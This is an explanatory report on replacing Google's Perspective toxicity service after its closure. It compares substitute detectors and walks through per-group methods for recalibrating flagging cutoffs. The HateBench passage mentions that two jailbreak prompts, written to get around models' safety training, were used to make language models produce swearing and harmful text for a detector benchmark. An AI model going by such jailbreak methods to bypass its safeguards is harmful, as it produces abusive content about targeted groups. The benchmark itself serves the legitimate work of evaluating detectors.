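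The problem is worse when researchers use Perspective both to label a language model's training text and to grade its output, as some have. If Perspective treats reclaimed slurs as toxic, the model learns to avoid them and gets a better grade for doing so. No person judges the text at either stage, so no one would catch the mistake.

Reporting the cutoff would not have fixed every study. Hartmann and colleagues cite one that compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. The best F1 score at any cutoff was 0.33.

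An archive of Perspective scores was released to preserve some of the evidence. It covers 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, scored between May and August 2026 on six attributes, including identity attack. The archive records when Perspective scored each text, because the service provides no version number. It contains record numbers instead of the texts, so users must match the scores to the original datasets.

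HateCheck and HateDay are in the archive, so anyone can calculate the 2026 model's errors on them at any cutoff, even after the service closes. For example, a reader can check how far above 0.5 the 2026 model scored HateCheck's harmless replies that quote hate. Nobody can use the archive to recover the 2020 scores or score a new comment.

Hartmann and colleagues also ask Jigsaw to release the models for each language, the instructions to annotators and the remaining data on score distributions. They point out that Meta handed Dynabench, a platform for testing language models, to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing it. Releasing the models would let people practise evading them, but people could already do that through the free service.

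They acknowledge that their criticism may make Perspective look worse than its rivals. Jigsaw published papers, training data and tests of its own models' bias, so outsiders could document Perspective's faults. Closed competitors gave outsiders much less to examine. The audit of commercial services supports this caution, since Perspective ranked implicit hate better than three of its four rivals.

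### Three kinds of replacement

Detoxify, which was trained on data from Jigsaw, looks like the easiest substitute because its identity-attack score has the same definition as Perspective's. A site can also keep its own copy, so the model won't change unless the site updates it. But Detoxify covers seven languages, while Perspective covers eighteen. According to Detoxify's documentation, it also tends to treat swearing as toxic whatever the writer's intent.

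OpenAI's moderation service is free and has 13 fixed categories. Hartmann and colleagues object that clients call it by a name that always refers to the latest model, so the effect of a given cutoff can change when the model is updated, as it did with Perspective.

Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, are language models that check a text against a written policy. A client can download them and write its own policy, which lets it define protected groups more precisely than Jigsaw did. But it also has to keep a record of the policy's wording, because a new policy can change the results as much as a new model can.

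*HateBench* compares Perspective's identity-attack score with seven other detectors, including OpenAI's service and two versions of Detoxify. The researchers asked six language models to say something good, neutral or harmful about each of 34 groups. They also used two jailbreak prompts (instructions designed to get around a model's safety training). After removing refusals, they had 7,838 texts and labelled 3,641 of them hateful.

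The table covers six of the eight detectors. LFTW and TweetHate are research classifiers. The false positive rates follow from the published precision and recall. The last column gives the F1 score, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes, on comments people wrote on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube.

| Detector | Recall, machine-written | False positive rate, machine-written | Average F1, human-written |
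|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, identity attack | 87% | 22% | 0.68 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 90% | 19% | 0.63 |
| Detoxify, original | 86% | 28% | 0.60 |
| Detoxify, unbiased | 76% | 29% | 0.54 |
| LFTW | 85% | 19% | 0.66 |
| TweetHate | 81% | 8% | 0.74 |

OpenAI's service made fewer errors of both kinds than Perspective on the machine-written texts but did worse on the human-written ones. The last column is more relevant to a newspaper. Both versions of Detoxify did worse than Perspective throughout, although they share its definition. TweetHate did best on the human-written comments, but its developers trained it on 13 collections of tweets, and some of the test comments also come from Twitter.

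Perspective's false positive rate was about 19% on harmless texts from GPT-3.5 and 54% on those from GPT-4. *HateBench* concludes that detectors lose effectiveness on text from newer language models, but profanity may be a simpler explanation. Both jailbreak prompts told the model to swear constantly, and 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. One harmless text praises women's multitasking with three swear words in two sentences. Few people write like that, and both language models are now old, so the rise to 54% is weak evidence about how Perspective performs on real comments.

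A site could instead ask a general-purpose language model whether each comment is hateful. Wang and Song tested four inexpensive models (DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash) on HateCheck in September 2026. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful sentences caught and the share of harmless sentences passed, was between 95% and 97%, compared with about 69% for Perspective in 2020. HateCheck has been public for years, so the models may have seen its sentences in training, but the improvement is very large.

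Wang and Song then compared GLM's false flags across groups. GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. But 8 of its 13 mistakes on those sentences involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On the 96 harmless templates that exist for all seven groups, GLM's false-flag rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points above the average for the others. Most of the other gaps also shrank on these shared templates, although 96 templates are too few to measure small gaps well.

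Hy4 and DeepSeek still missed hate against some groups more often than others. With the same 325 hateful templates used for each group, Hy4's miss rate for women was 8.3 percentage points above its average for the other groups, and DeepSeek's was 4.4 points above. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as a personal dislike, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

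Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not reliably help. Hy4's gap for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points, which could be due to chance. Its gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points, because the definition doesn't mention immigration status and Hy4 applied it literally.

A cutoff on a model's stated confidence may not help either. Wang and Song asked each model to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 1. MiniMax gave a rating of at least 0.9 for 84% of its mistakes, so a site that sent moderators only the answers rated below 0.9 would miss most of the mistakes. The models' ratings were not noticeably lower for errors about women than for other errors, so a cutoff would not close the gap in errors about women.

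### Keeping the same share of flags

An old cutoff doesn't transfer to a new model because the new model may use the scale differently, rank comments differently or apply a different definition of an identity attack. The client has to decide what to keep the same.

The easiest method is to keep the share of flagged comments the same, which requires no labels. The client scores the same comments with both models and finds the share that the old cutoff flagged under the old model. It then sets the new cutoff so that it flags the same share of comments under the new model.

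In RealToxicityPrompts, for example, a cutoff of 0.75 flagged 25% of the sentences in 2020, and a cutoff of 0.5 flagged the same share in 2023 (24,947 of 99,343). Cutoffs of 0.5 in 2020 and 0.25 in 2023 each flagged about half. Someone who kept the cutoff at 0.5 would have flagged about half as many sentences in 2023 as in 2020. These matches apply only to that collection.

Choosing a new cutoff that flags the same share of comments as the old one suits a site whose moderators can read a fixed number of comments. But if the old cutoff flagged too many or too few, the new one can do the same, and the method doesn't account for which groups the flagged comments are about. It can also fail with a model such as Llama Guard, whose scores are almost all near 0 or 1. If 6% of comments score close to 1 and nearly all the others close to 0, a site that used to flag 3% may find no cutoff that still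 flags 3%.

### Choosing a false positive rate for each group

The other method starts from the harm to people whose harmless comments are wrongly flagged. The client chooses an acceptable false positive rate, say 2%, and labels comments about each group. For each group, it then finds the score that 2% of the harmless comments reach.

Suppose a site has 2,000 comments about group A and 2,000 about group B, and 100 in each set are hateful. With a cutoff of 0.7, the old model flagged 320 of the 4,000 comments, or 8%. The table shows how many comments reach each possible cutoff on the new model.

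| New cutoff | A, hateful | A, harmless | B, hateful | B, harmless | All flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 55 | 19 | 30 | 6 | 110 |
| 0.6 | 70 | 38 | 45 | 11 | 164 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 76 | 58 | 19 | 233 |
| 0.4 | 88 | 133 | 70 | 29 | 320 |
| 0.3 | 93 | 228 | 80 | 38 | 439 |

To keep flagging 8% of comments, the site needs a cutoff of 0.4. For a false positive rate of 2%, it can flag 38 of the 1,900 harmless comments about each group, so it needs a cutoff of 0.6 for group A and 0.3 for group B.

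| Rule | Attacks caught | Harmless comments flagged | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, 0.7 | 130 | 190 | 8% | 2% |
| New model, still 0.7 | 85 | 25 | 1% | 0.3% |
| New model, same share (0.4) | 158 | 162 | 7% | 1.5% |
| New model, 2% for each group (0.6 and 0.3) | 150 | 76 | 2% | 2% |
| New model, at most 2% with one cutoff (0.6) | 115 | 49 | 2% | 0.6% |

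Leaving the cutoff at 0.7 would let through 45 attacks that the old model caught. Changing the cutoff to flag the same share of comments as before would catch more attacks than the old model did, because the new model is better. It would still flag harmless comments about A at a much higher rate than harmless comments about B.

With a separate cutoff for each group, the site catches 8 fewer attacks than with a cutoff of 0.4 but wrongly flags 86 fewer comments. If all attacks count equally, the 0.4 cutoff, which matches the old share, is better only if a missed attack is more than 10.75 times as bad as a wrongful flag. Separate cutoffs also protect group A less and group B more, because the site would catch 70 attacks on A instead of 88, and 80 attacks on B instead of 70. A site that can't tell which group a comment is about would need the single cutoff of 0.6, which misses 35 more attacks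 than the separate cutoffs.

Because most comments are harmless, the site doesn't need to label all 4,000. It can start with the highest-scoring comments about each group and work down until it has found about 38 harmless ones, which takes 108 labels for A and 118 for B. With so few harmless comments above the cutoff, the true false positive rate for each group could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 2.7%.

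Labelling from the top also misses hateful comments with low scores, so a detector that failed to recognise a slur would pass this check. The site also needs known examples of hate against each group, including polite and coded ones, to see how many score below the new cutoff. Moderators' past removals can supply some of these, and comments that readers reported can supply others that the old model missed.

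Researchers who track hate over time should score the same comments with both models, whichever method they use. If they adjusted the new cutoff until January's share of flagged comments matched December's, they would erase any real change between the two months. Perspective's clients can compare the models only on comments that the service scored before it closed.
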